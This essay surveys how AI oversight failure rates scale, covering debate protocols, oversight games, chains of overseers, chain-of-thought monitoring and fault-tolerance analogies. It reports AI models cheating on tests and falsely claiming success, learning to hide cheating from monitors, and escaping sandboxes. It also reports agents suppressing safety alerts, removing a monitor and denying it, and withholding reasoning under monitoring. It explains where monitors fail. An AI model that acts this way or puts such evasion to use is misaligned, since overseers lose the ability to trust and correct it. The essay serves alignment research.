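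For example, suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works, and the conclusion is that most studies did. Reversing that conclusion would require flaws in a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4. If the conclusion depends on all of ten subclaims being right, ρ is 10. Training needs on the order of ρ^d debates to get a useful signal, where d is the number of stages. With three stages, that is 64 debates for ρ = 4 and 1,000 for ρ = 10. So when one wrong step can ruin the argument, debate is no better than searching all 1,000 steps at random.

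Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two main results. An honest prover who knows the answer to every subclaim, and has a stable way to split the question, gets an expected payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the estimator does. And for any prover, some estimator can hold the average payoff to

(share of questions answered correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η

where η is a margin that shrinks as the estimator uses more computation. A prover who lies on half the questions therefore loses about half of its reward. This second result holds even if the prover's way of splitting the question is unstable. An unstable argument loses whether it's true or false, so the protocol turns possible misses into false alarms.

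In the proof, the estimator's computation grows as 1/η², and the limit on wrong answers after successful training is proportional to η. Halving that limit therefore takes four times the computation, which is a power law with b = 0.5. Questions that lack a suitable split must also become rarer in proportion. A better estimator might need less computation, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how much is unavoidable. Computation also grows as 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each split. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so practical splits would have to have few subclaims.

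The guarantee is an average over questions, unlike the soundness error of an interactive proof. A prover that is right 99.9% of the time could still be wrong on the few questions where a mistake does the most harm. The protocol also treats the final human judgement as correct. A July 2026 revision corrected the original theorem's definition of stability. Experiments with trained models remain future work.

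### Judgements that nobody can test directly

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend, may contain many steps on which the final human judgement is wrong. They consider a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of the research needed to make the next generation of agents safe.

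The paper distinguishes crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success. Many fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, people agree on whether a photograph contains a bus, even though nobody can define precisely what a bus looks like. Human judgement is systematically wrong on the fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, so adding reviewers doesn't help.

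The most important such task is the overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next agent isn't secretly pursuing a goal of its own. Developers can't safely test this by putting the agent where it could do serious harm and watching, so they have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, experiments on deliberately misaligned models and measurements of a model's internal activity. Someone then has to judge how much a good result on a substitute reveals about the agent's behaviour in the real world.

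Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-written research to contain systematic errors that reviewers miss, because training on human approval removes only the mistakes people notice. AI agents may also make mistakes that no human would think to look for. For example, an agent testing a model for hidden goals might save the test in a file whose name reveals the test's purpose to that model.

Current systems misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes similar overselling and unfinished work, mostly on larger and harder tasks. Bowkis and colleagues accept that reviewers can still catch many of these errors fairly easily, but they are concerned about work that is harder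 to verify. In most sciences, later experiments expose earlier mistakes, as happened with the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists believed light travelled through. In alignment, a mistake could be exposed by the release of a dangerous system.

### When every step is right and the conclusion is wrong

A safety assessment can fail even if every study behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next agent is safe, but all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. Someone who treats the papers as independent evidence will be far too confident that the agent is safe.

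A simple case shows how large the mistake can be. Suppose each paper has a 5% chance of being wrong, and the conclusion holds if more than half of them are right. The conclusion is wrong about 0.006% of the time if the errors are independent, and 10% of the time if they are related in the worst possible way. Checking the papers one by one won't reveal which figure applies, because the individual papers look the same in both cases. Comparing them in pairs won't either, because a group of papers can depend on each other even if no two of them appear related.

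Splitting the assessment into smaller questions therefore leaves two difficult jobs. The first is answering the smaller questions that still require judgement, such as how relevant an experiment on one model is to another. Bowkis and colleagues think splitting would help if these questions were easier than the original one, but nobody knows how often they are. The second is combining the answers. Most forms of debate assume that the conclusion follows logically if each step is right, whereas a safety assessment combines pieces of evidence that are uncertain and related to one another.

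Prover-estimator debate deals with part of this problem. The estimator gives probabilities for every combination of true and false subclaims, so it can represent the possibility that all ten papers fail together. ρ-stability also allows for errors that are related in any way. The drawback is that ten papers, each with a 5% chance of error, support only the 10% bound, not the 0.006% they would support if their errors were independent.

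### Whether evaluating is easier than producing

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, gives the main argument for optimism in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), which is that evaluating something is generally easier than producing it. Computer scientists believe that many problems have solutions that are hard to find but quick to check. People can also tell who is winning a match they couldn't play in and compare phones they couldn't build.

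Leike's example from research is NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours, while four reviews of three hours each take 12. Yet when two committees judged the same papers, they agreed on 77% of the decisions to accept or reject.

In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) gave the example of bugs in a large codebase, which people are bad at finding but can easily confirm if an AI assistant names the line and an input that makes it fail. An overseer with an assistant can then judge work that neither could judge alone, and can use that work to train the next assistant. Leike also argued that if alignment research were as hard to evaluate as to produce, human researchers would be in trouble anyway, because nobody could convince anyone else that a solution was right.

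These examples show that evaluating work often takes less effort than producing it, but low failure rates also require the evaluation to be accurate. Two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree on 62.5% of them, so 77% agreement is clearly above chance, but the judgements are still noisy. Mistakes that both committees make also don't show up as disagreement. Leike's point about human researchers doesn't address the possibility that people may find flawed proposals too convincing.

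A critic in the discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment*, another of Leike's essays, made the related objection that choosing the research that looks best to reviewers also favours research that fools them, so evaluation loses its advantage. Leike names exceptions to his principle. Forging or hiding something can be easier than detecting it, as cryptography shows. Work designed to mislead may be much harder to evaluate than honest work. And if AI-written code might be malicious, making it too risky to run before review, writing the program again could be easier than finding a hidden flaw.

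Leike, now at Anthropic, reported in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that his team's research on scalable oversight had focused on hard fuzzy tasks for much of 2025 but had made little progress on them. He remains optimistic because researchers can measure progress in many other areas, for example by having one AI model search for bad behaviour in another. Decisions that depend on research taste take up only a small part of his team's time, and he thinks targeted training or repeated replication could make up for weak judgement. A reader replied that nobody can isolate these decisions, because an agent writing ordinary research code makes dozens of them, such as what to plot and which patterns to mention, and checking them all is impractical for reviewers.

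Joe Carlsmith notes in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025) that other fields have similar problems with evaluation. He finds this reassuring, because companies that want to automate valuable work will put a lot of effort into solving those problems. But he warns that the solutions may come too late for alignment, and that mistakes in other fields may matter less.

### Which tasks can be split

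Formal proofs meet the conditions best. If a mathematician or an AI model writes a proof in a language such as Lean, a program can check every step against fixed rules. Checking even 1,000 steps takes little effort, and obfuscation doesn't help a flawed proof pass because nobody has to guess where the flaw is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Lean for the mathematical parts of a debate and prover-estimator debate for the rest. People still have to make one judgement, which is whether the formal statement means what they intended.

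Judging code can be split almost entirely into checkable steps if the code has a full specification and the developer supplies a machine-checkable proof that the code satisfies it. The weak point is then the specification, which might omit a requirement. For example, a specification for a sorting program might define the correct output but not forbid sending the data to someone else. If the developer supplies only tests, a flaw that appears on very few inputs is still hard to catch.

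Ordinary software and questions with plenty of separate evidence partly meet the conditions. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' example of code review, the prover must supply enough tests to make a good case together, even if no single test is convincing. The same approach suits judging whether most studies support a drug. It works less well for finding a single backdoor or for evidence that all relies on one assumption.

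Overall safety assessments and decisions about which research to pursue don't currently meet the conditions. People may be wrong about the individual steps, they have no reliable rule for combining them, and they can't safely test the conclusion. To study whether splitting could help, Bowkis and colleagues propose using questions that experts can answer and other people can't. Researchers could treat the experts' answers as correct and measure how much closer a given protocol brings non-experts to those answers.

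## What changes when the overseen system is stronger or adapts

The curves described so far are based on a fixed set of errors, each with its own chance of detection. But a stronger model may make fewer but subtler mistakes, training may favour mistakes that go unnoticed, and a model might even try to evade detection. The residual failure rate can then rise even if the overseer's effort stays the same.

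### Oversight as a game

Joshua Engels, David Baek and colleagues studied the effect of the capability gap in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, which is the overseer, and a Houdini, which tries to get past it. The models play both roles against each other, and the results give each model two Elo ratings, one as a Guard and one as a Houdini. Elo ratings come from chess. A Guard with rating E_G beats a Houdini with rating E_H with probability

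P(Guard wins) = 1/(1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

If the ratings are equal, the Guard loses half its games. A Guard 400 points ahead loses one in 11, and one 800 points ahead loses one in 101.

The researchers wanted to know how skill at such a game depends on general capability, which they measured with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They propose a curve with two plateaus. Below some level of capability, a model cannot play the game at all, and a slightly more capable model does no better. Above that level, its rating in the game rises linearly with general capability. The rating levels off once the model plays as well as possible, as a perfect tic-tac-toe player does. All three parts of the curve appeared in a simple counting game, for which models wrote programs that played each other.

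Four other games are closer to oversight:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to work out which other player is secretly working against them.
- In Debate, a judge reads an argument between two models and decides which is right. The judge is the Guard.
- In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a flaw in a program, and the Guard says whether the program contains one.
- In Wargames, the Houdini plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, and the Guard plays the company's monitor. A third model decides what happens.

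More capable models were better Guards in all four games. In Debate and Wargames, they were hardly any better as Houdinis, so capability helped the overseer more. In Mafia, it helped both sides but the Guards more. Houdinis gained more than Guards only in Backdoor Code, and Engels and colleagues found that this was because stronger models more often produced a flaw that worked. The working flaws of stronger models were no harder to detect than those of weaker ones.

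### Chains of overseers

If a system is too strong for people to oversee directly, they might use a chain of models. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which becomes trusted if it passes and checks the next. Every level has to succeed, so the chain's chance of success is the product of the chances at each level. The table gives the estimated success rates for a system 400 points above the first trusted overseer in general capability, with the best number of levels for each game.

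| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The Debate figure is less impressive than it looks, because a judge picking a side at random would be right half the time.

A longer chain has smaller steps but more of them. Suppose that Guards and Houdinis gain equally from general capability, that the final system is Δ points above the first overseer, and that a Guard is A points ahead of a Houdini with the same general capability. With n equal steps, each Guard faces a Houdini that is Δ/n points more capable, so its lead is A − Δ/n. The chance that all n levels succeed is

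[1 + 10^(−(A − Δ/n)/400)]^(−n)

The researchers evaluate the product for every number of levels n from 1 to 20 and choose the n with the largest product. The next table gives the formula's results for a gap of 800 points.

| Levels | Guard has no advantage (A = 0) | A = 400 | A = 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 9.1% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 25.0% | 82.6% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 33.3% | 88.3% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 32.6% | 88.3% |
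| 10 | 0.008% | 23.0% | 85.4% |

A chain helps only if the game favours the Guard. Otherwise, each added level is another chance to fail, and a single step is best. When the Guard's advantage A is large, the best chain has about one level for every 174 points of the gap Δ. By the formula, the chance of failure is then roughly proportional to Δ · 10^(−A/400). Doubling the gap doubles the failure rate, while 400 more points of advantage cut it tenfold, so a game that favours the Guard reduces failures much more than a longer chain does.

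These estimates go well beyond the data. The 14 models in the study had Chatbot Arena scores from 1103 to 1377, a spread of 274 points, so the figures for a gap of 400 come from extending the fitted lines and assuming they don't plateau. The strongest model was a version of GPT-4o from early 2025, far behind current ones. The researchers also told the Houdinis to misbehave, and a model with its own reasons to misbehave may act differently. Human readers could often spot the flaws in Backdoor Code.

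The study did not run a whole chain. Multiplying the results of separate games assumes that the levels are independent. In a real chain, the overseer at each level is the system that passed the previous level, so one mistake could make every later check unreliable.

A developer would also have to repeat the process for each new generation of systems. If the process fails with probability p each time, and a single failure means permanent loss of control, the chance of keeping control through N generations is (1 − p)^N. If p is 10%, this chance falls below one half after seven generations.

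### From ratings to a power law

The Elo formula can also say something about the shape of the decline. What follows is an inference from the formula and not a finding of the study. Let D be the overseer's lead over the system it oversees. When D is large, the overseer fails with probability close to 10^(−D/400), so every 400 points cut failures about tenfold. Now suppose that the overseer's rating rises by s points whenever its compute grows tenfold. With C times as much compute, the failure rate becomes

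R(C) ≈ 10^(−(D + s · log10 C)/400) = 10^(−D/400) · C^(−s/400)

which is power-law decline with exponent b = s/400.

| Rating points per tenfold compute (s) | Exponent b | Compute needed to cut failures tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.125 | 100 million times as much |
| 100 | 0.25 | 10,000 times |
| 200 | 0.5 | 100 times |
| 400 | 1 | 10 times |

If the overseer's rating plateaus, its failure rate has a floor. An overseer that can never get more than 600 points ahead of the system it oversees will fail at least about 3% of the time, however much compute it has.

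This power law applies when extra compute is used for a stronger overseer, but the compute could instead be used to repeat the same check. Suppose a check misses 10% of errors. Doubling the compute to run a second, independent check would leave 1% undetected, whereas using it for a stronger overseer with b = 0.5 would leave about 7%. A stronger overseer is the better use of compute when the repeated checks would all miss the same errors.

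The inference depends on two assumptions that could easily be wrong. One is that ratings rise with the logarithm of compute. If they rose in proportion to compute, failures would fall exponentially. The researchers compared ratings with general capability, not compute, so they give no value for s. The other assumption is that the Elo formula holds when failures are rare. The researchers ran 50 wargames for each pair of models, which is enough to estimate a failure rate of 30% but not one of 0.1%. A bell curve would fit moderate win rates almost as well as the Elo formula and would make rare failures much rarer.

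The overseen system usually gets more compute too. Suppose both sides gain g points of general capability from each tenfold increase. If m_G and m_H are the rating points that a Guard and a Houdini get from each point of general capability, every tenfold increase multiplies the failure rate by

10^(−(m_G − m_H) · g/400)

as long as the Guard is well ahead. Failures fall only if m_G is greater than m_H. If the two are equal, the overseer has to keep increasing its compute just to hold the failure rate where it is. If m_H is greater, as in Backdoor Code, the failure rate rises even though both sides grow at the same pace.

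### Training can favour the errors an overseer misses

The games involve already trained models, but training can also adapt a model to its overseer, without any intention on the model's part. Reinforcement learning makes highly rewarded behaviour more common. If an overseer decides the reward, training discourages the errors the overseer catches and may encourage the ones it misses.

Suppose a model attempts difficult coding tasks in one of three ways. Honest attempts succeed and earn a reward 60% of the time, and the overseer never flags them as cheating. Crude cheats fool the overseer 10% of the time, and subtle cheats fool it 99% of the time. At the start, 1% of attempts are crude cheats and 0.1% are subtle ones. Each round of training reinforces each kind of attempt in proportion to its average reward.

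| Rounds of training | Honest attempts | Subtle cheats | Attempts flagged as cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.9% | 0.1% | 0.90% |
| 5 | 98.8% | 1.2% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 86.9% | 13.1% | 0.13% |
| 14 | 47.1% | 52.9% | 0.53% |
| 20 | 4.2% | 95.8% | 0.96% |

After five rounds, subtle cheats are 12 times as common as at the start, but the overseer flags far fewer attempts, so the system appears to have improved greatly. After 20 rounds, almost every attempt is a cheat, yet the overseer flags about the same share of attempts as it did at the start.

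In this example, more effort helps only beyond a threshold. Subtle cheats stop spreading once they earn less than honest work, which takes 51 independent checks of each attempt. With 50 checks they still spread, though very slowly. A penalty can replace the extra checks. If the penalty for a detected cheat is more than 39 times the reward for a successful attempt, subtle cheats earn less than honest work even with one check. Neither remedy works on a cheat that the overseer never detects. Real training is more complicated, and if the model gets better at the tasks, honest attempts may come to earn more than cheats.

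Researchers ran into this problem early on with reward models, which are networks that predict how people would rate an answer. Asking people to rate every answer would be too slow, so developers train a language model to get high scores from the reward model. At first, the answers improve. With further training, the scores may keep rising while people like the answers less, because the language model has learned to produce answers that the reward model scores too highly. Researchers call this reward-model over-optimisation.

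In a more recent case, OpenAI used GPT-4o to look for signs of cheating in stronger models' chains of thought, the intermediate steps that reasoning models write out before they answer. According to BGR's *Frontier AI Like O3-Mini Can Cheat To Achieve Goals*, models monitored in this way learned to conceal their intention to cheat.

Paul Christiano explains in *Handling adversarial errors* why errors during learning could be so damaging. A good learning algorithm may be guaranteed to make only a limited number of mistakes before it learns to avoid them, but those mistakes could happen at any time, and the guarantee covers only mistakes that lead to a worse reward. If overseers review a random 1% of a system's decisions, each mistake counted by the guarantee means about 99 bad decisions that nobody reviews and one that someone corrects. Ten mistakes would mean about 1,000 bad decisions.

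If overseers review a share f of decisions, the expected number of bad decisions before each correction is 1/f. Doubling review therefore halves the damage, which is a power law with b = 1. This is acceptable if each bad decision does little damage, but it doesn't help if the first one is catastrophic.

Splitting a judgement into steps can make the problem worse. Christiano imagines asking an AI system whether the number of primes between 1 and 8,000 is odd or even. The overseer asks the same question about each half of the range and checks that the answers are consistent. It then picks one half and repeats the process until it reaches a single number that a person can check. If the system is wrong only about whether 1 is prime, its answer for the full range will be wrong, but each full sequence of questions has a 1 in 8,000 chance of reaching the mistake. The system could therefore give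 the wrong answer thousands of times before anyone corrects it.

Christiano also describes how errors could come at the worst possible time. Training searches through many possible models and keeps one that performs well. That model may do what its developers want, or it may behave well only as long as its survival depends on it, in which case it could behave differently once the stakes are high. He admits that this sounds outlandish. He prefers to design systems that can survive a few errors even at the worst moments, and to keep correcting them in use, because each lapse then gives an honest alternative an advantage. He also suggests directing overseers to the cases most likely to surprise the learner, since random review might never reach them.

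### Whether models can monitor other models

In his post on Windows on Theory, Barak writes that developers have arguably passed the point where people can supervise models reliably and at scale, but can still improve alignment, partly because they can use models to monitor other models. He says this monitoring works because models haven't shown very significant scheming (secretly pursuing long-term goals of their own) or collusion. He considers this absence perhaps the best news about AI safety so far, but warns that if models do become schemers, even measuring their alignment will be hard.

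In the discussion that followed, a former OpenAI employee distinguished between misaligned and adversarially misaligned models. A misaligned model has absorbed its instructions imperfectly. It might overstate its confidence or use a loophole instead of solving a task, but it isn't working against its developers. An adversarially misaligned model works against them and reasons about how to keep people from discovering its goals.

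Barak accepted the distinction. He said a merely misaligned model still does something related to its instructions, so asking it to check another model's work can improve reliability. But an adversarially misaligned monitor could ignore its instructions entirely and collude with the model it was supposed to watch.

In terms of the common-cause formula, the disagreement is about how high the floor is. The floor here is the probability that the models are adversarially misaligned and all the monitors let a harmful action through. Adding monitors reduces failures very effectively if that probability is very small, but if it is 5%, adding monitors of the same kind cannot bring the failure rate below 5%. Barak's optimism amounts to thinking that the floor is currently low.

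His critics reply that low detected misalignment doesn't establish low actual misalignment. One compares the inference to weighing a tiny shaving of iron on a crude balance and concluding from a reading of zero that iron weighs nothing. Another argues that developers will keep training away whatever misbehaviour they can see, so their models will look aligned over time no matter what remains. This is another case of selection. The table of cheats shows how it could happen, because the share of flagged attempts falls sharply in the first five rounds while hidden cheating grows.

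Barak asked whether his critics believed that current models had large amounts of undetected misalignment, given that people's everyday experience also suggests improvement. One critic answered that nobody can reliably tell, and that everyday experience could miss misalignment just as formal tests could. Barak accepts that observed and actual alignment differ, but he thinks the gap is limited because tests and monitoring, though imperfect, are still useful.

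Another reader asked why worried researchers cite examples of AI models lying if tests reveal so little. The reply was that a positive result is more informative than a negative one, as with a test for one strain of flu. Someone who tests positive almost certainly has that strain, but a negative result doesn't rule out other illnesses.

A clean audit record proves less when auditors are less likely to recognise collusion. Suppose auditors look at 3,000 independent cases and find no collusion. They can be 95% confident that collusion they would recognise occurs in fewer than 0.1% of cases. If they recognise half of all collusion, the upper limit on the actual rate is 0.2%, and if they recognise only one case in a hundred, it is 10%. More audits lower these limits, but only if someone knows roughly how good the auditors are at recognising collusion. Researchers can estimate this, for example,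 by training some models to collude and testing whether auditors notice.

The trend may also be a poor guide to the future. One participant suggested that a model will scheme only if it has misaligned goals, resists correction, gets around the guardrails on its behaviour and reasons correctly about its own situation. If the first three each have a probability of 90% and the last has 0.1%, multiplying them gives a scheming rate of about 0.07%. If the last then rises to 50%, the rate rises to about 36%. Barak wasn't sure he agreed with this way of dividing up the problem. *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment*, a post replying to him, argues more broadly that making current models behave well is a different problem from making a superintelligence safe, and that progress on one need not carry over to the other.

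Events later in 2026 gave each side some support. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) summarises an investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, which found that about 700 agents took part and coordinated with each other. This is worrying evidence about collusion, although agents cooperating in an attack is different from a monitor protecting the model it watches. The investigators also used AI agents to analyse roughly 1,300 very long transcripts, and these agents repeatedly left out evidence, made errors and were overconfident. Monitors can therefore miss a great deal without colluding.

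OpenAI afterwards expanded its monitoring. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes probes that look for patterns in a model's internal activity, other models that review its reasoning and tool use, and investigating agents that read whole transcripts and decide whether to involve a person. When OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face attack, the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from their isolated environment, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Because the recording was fixed, this test could not show how agents would have behaved under the new monitoring. A live case in September is better evidence. Within 15 minutes, the system flagged a model that had reached the internet during training, and a person began reviewing the alert three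 minutes later.

In October, two of OpenAI's agents weakened the monitoring itself. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports that one suppressed safety alerts because it thought an instruction not to send messages also covered alerts. The other removed a safety monitor while copying some code and later wrongly denied it. Both had considered whether to keep the safeguards. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI agents turned off their own guardrails*, the company was investigating whether the cause was "benign overpersistence" or a specific tendency to evade monitoring. These possibilities correspond closely to the misaligned and adversarially misaligned cases, and OpenAI could not immediately tell which applied, even with full records of both incidents.

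Outside researchers may be able to help. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, examine its models from inside the company for four months. Apollo will assess whether training gave models a reason to subvert their developers, whether strong tests can provoke subversion, whether models have attempted it in internal use, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

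### Reading a model's reasoning

The last of those questions matters because reading the chain of thought has been one of the best ways to catch misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) explains that it can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) with many researchers from different organisations. That paper called the method promising but warned that it lets some misbehaviour through.

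In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) describes chain-of-thought monitoring as OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking whether alignment methods work. Much of a reasoning model's ability comes from the steps it writes down. If training rewards only the results, the model has no direct incentive to hide a bad intention in those steps. OpenAI therefore tries not to train on the reasoning, and it hid its first reasoning model's reasoning from users mainly to protect that reasoning from pressure to look good. This is a way to avoid the selection described above, because errors that appear in the reasoning don't affect the reward.

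But Pachocki now says that OpenAI's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring is "progressively diminishing", and he gives three reasons:

- Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems and with the use of tools. OpenAI has to supervise many of these interactions, so it is harder to keep the reasoning free of training pressure.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
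- Models can do much more without writing any reasoning down.

OpenAI's tests of its GPT-6 Astra model support the last two reasons. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports how often models complied when researchers told them to change how they wrote their reasoning. GPT-5.5 Thinking did so 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. When researchers told Astra they were monitoring its reasoning, it sometimes wrote much less. In some of its successful simulated attacks, it wrote no reasoning.

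The change was quick. In March 2026, OpenAI had presented models' poor control over their reasoning as good news for safety. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported a control rate of 0.3% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, though this was on longer chains of thought, which are harder to control. The accompanying study also found that more reinforcement learning reduced this control. Extending that finding to later models would have given a badly wrong prediction for Astra.

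Astra also did better than its predecessor in several broader safety tests. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, it triggered about half as many serious misalignment warnings. The number of warnings depends on how often a model misbehaves and on how much of that misbehaviour the monitor can detect. If the monitor were also half as likely to detect Astra's misbehaviour, half as many warnings would mean that Astra misbehaved just as often. OpenAI's figures don't establish that this happened, but a falling count is hard to interpret when monitoring is getting harder at the same time.

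A model's ability to control its reasoning does not prove that it intends to deceive. Inc. Russia reported on a later OpenAI study of models from GPT-5 to Astra, in which the models with more control were no better at evading monitors in some tests. The study attributed the loss of visible reasoning to architecture, training methods and efforts to save compute, as well as to greater capability. Fortune (2026) had earlier reported that Astra uses a more efficient design in which part of the reasoning never appears in natural language.

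An overseer that reads only a model's written reasoning can't catch misbehaviour that leaves no trace there, which puts a floor under its miss rate. If 5% of harmful actions leave no trace, a larger monitor or repeated readings will still miss that 5%. Evidence from the model's actions or internal activations could lower the floor. Pachocki hopes to train monitors that use activations together with the chain of thought. He doesn't think the problems are necessarily insurmountable, but he expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress.

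Developers can also run models that are easier to oversee. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI found that a fairly small model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a stronger model that writes out less of its reasoning. The small model is easier to monitor but uses more compute, which gets expensive across millions of requests. That extra compute is also supervision effort, even though the developer spends it on the overseen system.

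## Which comparisons with other fields hold

Computers, encrypted messages and airliners all fail far less often than the parts and people they depend on, and some AI researchers hope to borrow the methods that achieve this. *Odds Law* (2026) proposes a counterpart to the theorems that explain how reliable computers are possible, for AI systems that solve problems. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) suggests adapting error correction from communication, memory storage and quantum computing to language models. Each field has low failure rates for its own reasons, and only some of those reasons apply to AI oversight.

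### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, asked how to build a reliable machine from components that each give the wrong output with probability ε. In his simplest scheme, three copies of a machine do the same work, and a further component passes on the majority output. If each copy is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, and the majority component also fails with probability ε, the result is wrong with probability

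η* = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

A designer can then triple the tripled machine, and so on. The table applies the formula repeatedly to a machine that starts out wrong 20% of the time.

| Rounds of tripling | ε = 1% | ε = 8% | ε = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 11.2% | 16.7% | 26.2% |
| 2 | 4.4% | 14.3% | 30.2% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 12.6% | 33.1% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 11.2% | 37.2% |
| Limit | 1.0% | 10.7% | 50% |

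The threshold is ε = 1/6. Above it, each round of tripling makes the machine less reliable, until its output is no better than a coin toss. Components that compare more inputs could tolerate more noise, but *Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks* (2026) cites a proof that components with k inputs cannot compute reliably if ε is above 1/2 − 1/(2√k).

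Below the threshold, the machine is no more reliable than its last component, which is why the column for ε = 1% levels off at 1%. A panel of AI monitors has the same weakness if a single model collects their verdicts and makes the decision. If that model errs 1% of the time, adding monitors can't bring the failure rate much below 1%.

Von Neumann removed this floor by carrying each signal on a bundle of N lines. A bundle means "yes" if at least 93% of its lines are on and "no" if at most 7% are. After each operation, extra components compare lines drawn at random from the bundle and make its lines agree more closely. With ε = 0.5%, a bundle of 1,000 lines malfunctions about 3% of the time, one of 5,000 about six times in a million, and one of 10,000 about three times in ten billion. These figures are an editor's recalculations and differ slightly from the originals. Each further tenfold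 reduction in the malfunction rate takes about 1,200 more lines, so the rate falls exponentially with N. But if ε exceeds about 1.07%, no bundle is large enough to work reliably.

Von Neumann's scheme required too much hardware to be practical in 1952. A computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would have needed 14,000 lines in place of each one to run for eight hours between errors. The redundancy required grows slowly with the size of the machine, though. *Self correcting two dimensional arrays* (Gacs, 1989) describes his result as rebuilding a circuit of N perfect components from on the order of N log N unreliable ones.

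Von Neumann called a constant ε unrealistic, since a component's chance of failing may depend on its inputs, history and surroundings. He also warned that the lines must stay well shuffled. Otherwise, errors can feed back into the machine and grow instead of cancelling. AI reviewers that read each other's verdicts before giving their own could have the same problem.

### Quantum computers

nLab's *error threshold theorem* (2025) points out that people seldom discuss threshold theorems for ordinary chips because these chips now fail so rarely. Quantum computers still depend on such theorems because their basic units, qubits, fail often.

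*Understanding Quantum Information and Computation* (2025) sketches the argument behind the quantum version. Suppose a code stores one qubit's information in seven qubits and can correct any single error. The encoded operation then fails only if at least two things go wrong, which has a probability of about Cp², where p is the error rate of each part and C counts the harmful pairs of errors. This is an improvement if p is below 1/C. Encoding each of the seven qubits in the same way improves it again, and after k levels the failure probability is about

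(1/C) · (Cp)^(2^k)

If p is a tenth of the threshold, four levels reduce the failure probability to 10^−16 of the threshold but require at least 7^4 = 2,401 qubits for each original one. If p is above the threshold, each level makes failures more likely.

The surface code, the design behind the best-known experiments, arranges the qubits in a square grid. Just under half of them repeatedly compare their neighbours, and an ordinary computer works out from the comparisons which errors probably occurred. The code's distance d is the smallest number of errors that can change the stored information without any comparison revealing it. The error rate is roughly proportional to

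(p/p_thr)^((d+1)/2)

where p_thr is the threshold. If p is half the threshold, increasing d by two halves the error rate. If p is double the threshold, the formula gives twice as many errors for each step, and *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Error Correction* (2026) explains that larger codes do worse there because larger circuits have more places for errors to start.

Google Quantum AI and collaborators (2024) measured this decline in *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold*. Each increase of two in distance, from three to five to seven, cut the error rate by a factor of 2.14. At distance seven the error rate was 0.143% per cycle, and the stored information lasted 2.4 times as long as in the best single qubit. When the team added errors on purpose, larger codes stopped having an advantage once the comparisons were detecting errors about 20% of the time, where the curves for the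 three distances crossed.

The error rate falls exponentially with distance, but a grid of distance d needs 2d² − 1 qubits. The first row of the next table is Google's projection, and the other rows extend it using the measured factor of 2.14.

| Target error rate per cycle | Distance | Physical qubits |
|---|---|---|
| 10^−6 | 27 | 1,457 |
| 10^−9 | 45 | 4,049 |
| 10^−12 | 63 | 7,937 |
| 10^−15 | 81 | 13,121 |

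Quantum error correction is the standard example of exponential error suppression, but its failure rate falls somewhat slower than exponentially in the number of physical qubits. With n qubits, the rate falls as exp(−c√n), so quadrupling the qubits squares the error rate (Gidney 2025, *Quantum Error Correction goes FOOM*). Lowering the failure rate from 10^−6 to 10^−15 takes nine times as many qubits. It would take 2.5 times as many if the rate fell exponentially with the number of qubits, and a billion times as many if it followed a power law with b = 1.

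In quantum error correction, improving the physical qubits reduces errors far more than adding qubits does. Google's researchers estimate that halving the physical error rate would cut the logical error rate of a distance-27 qubit by four orders of magnitude, without adding any physical qubits.

### The floor in Google's repetition code

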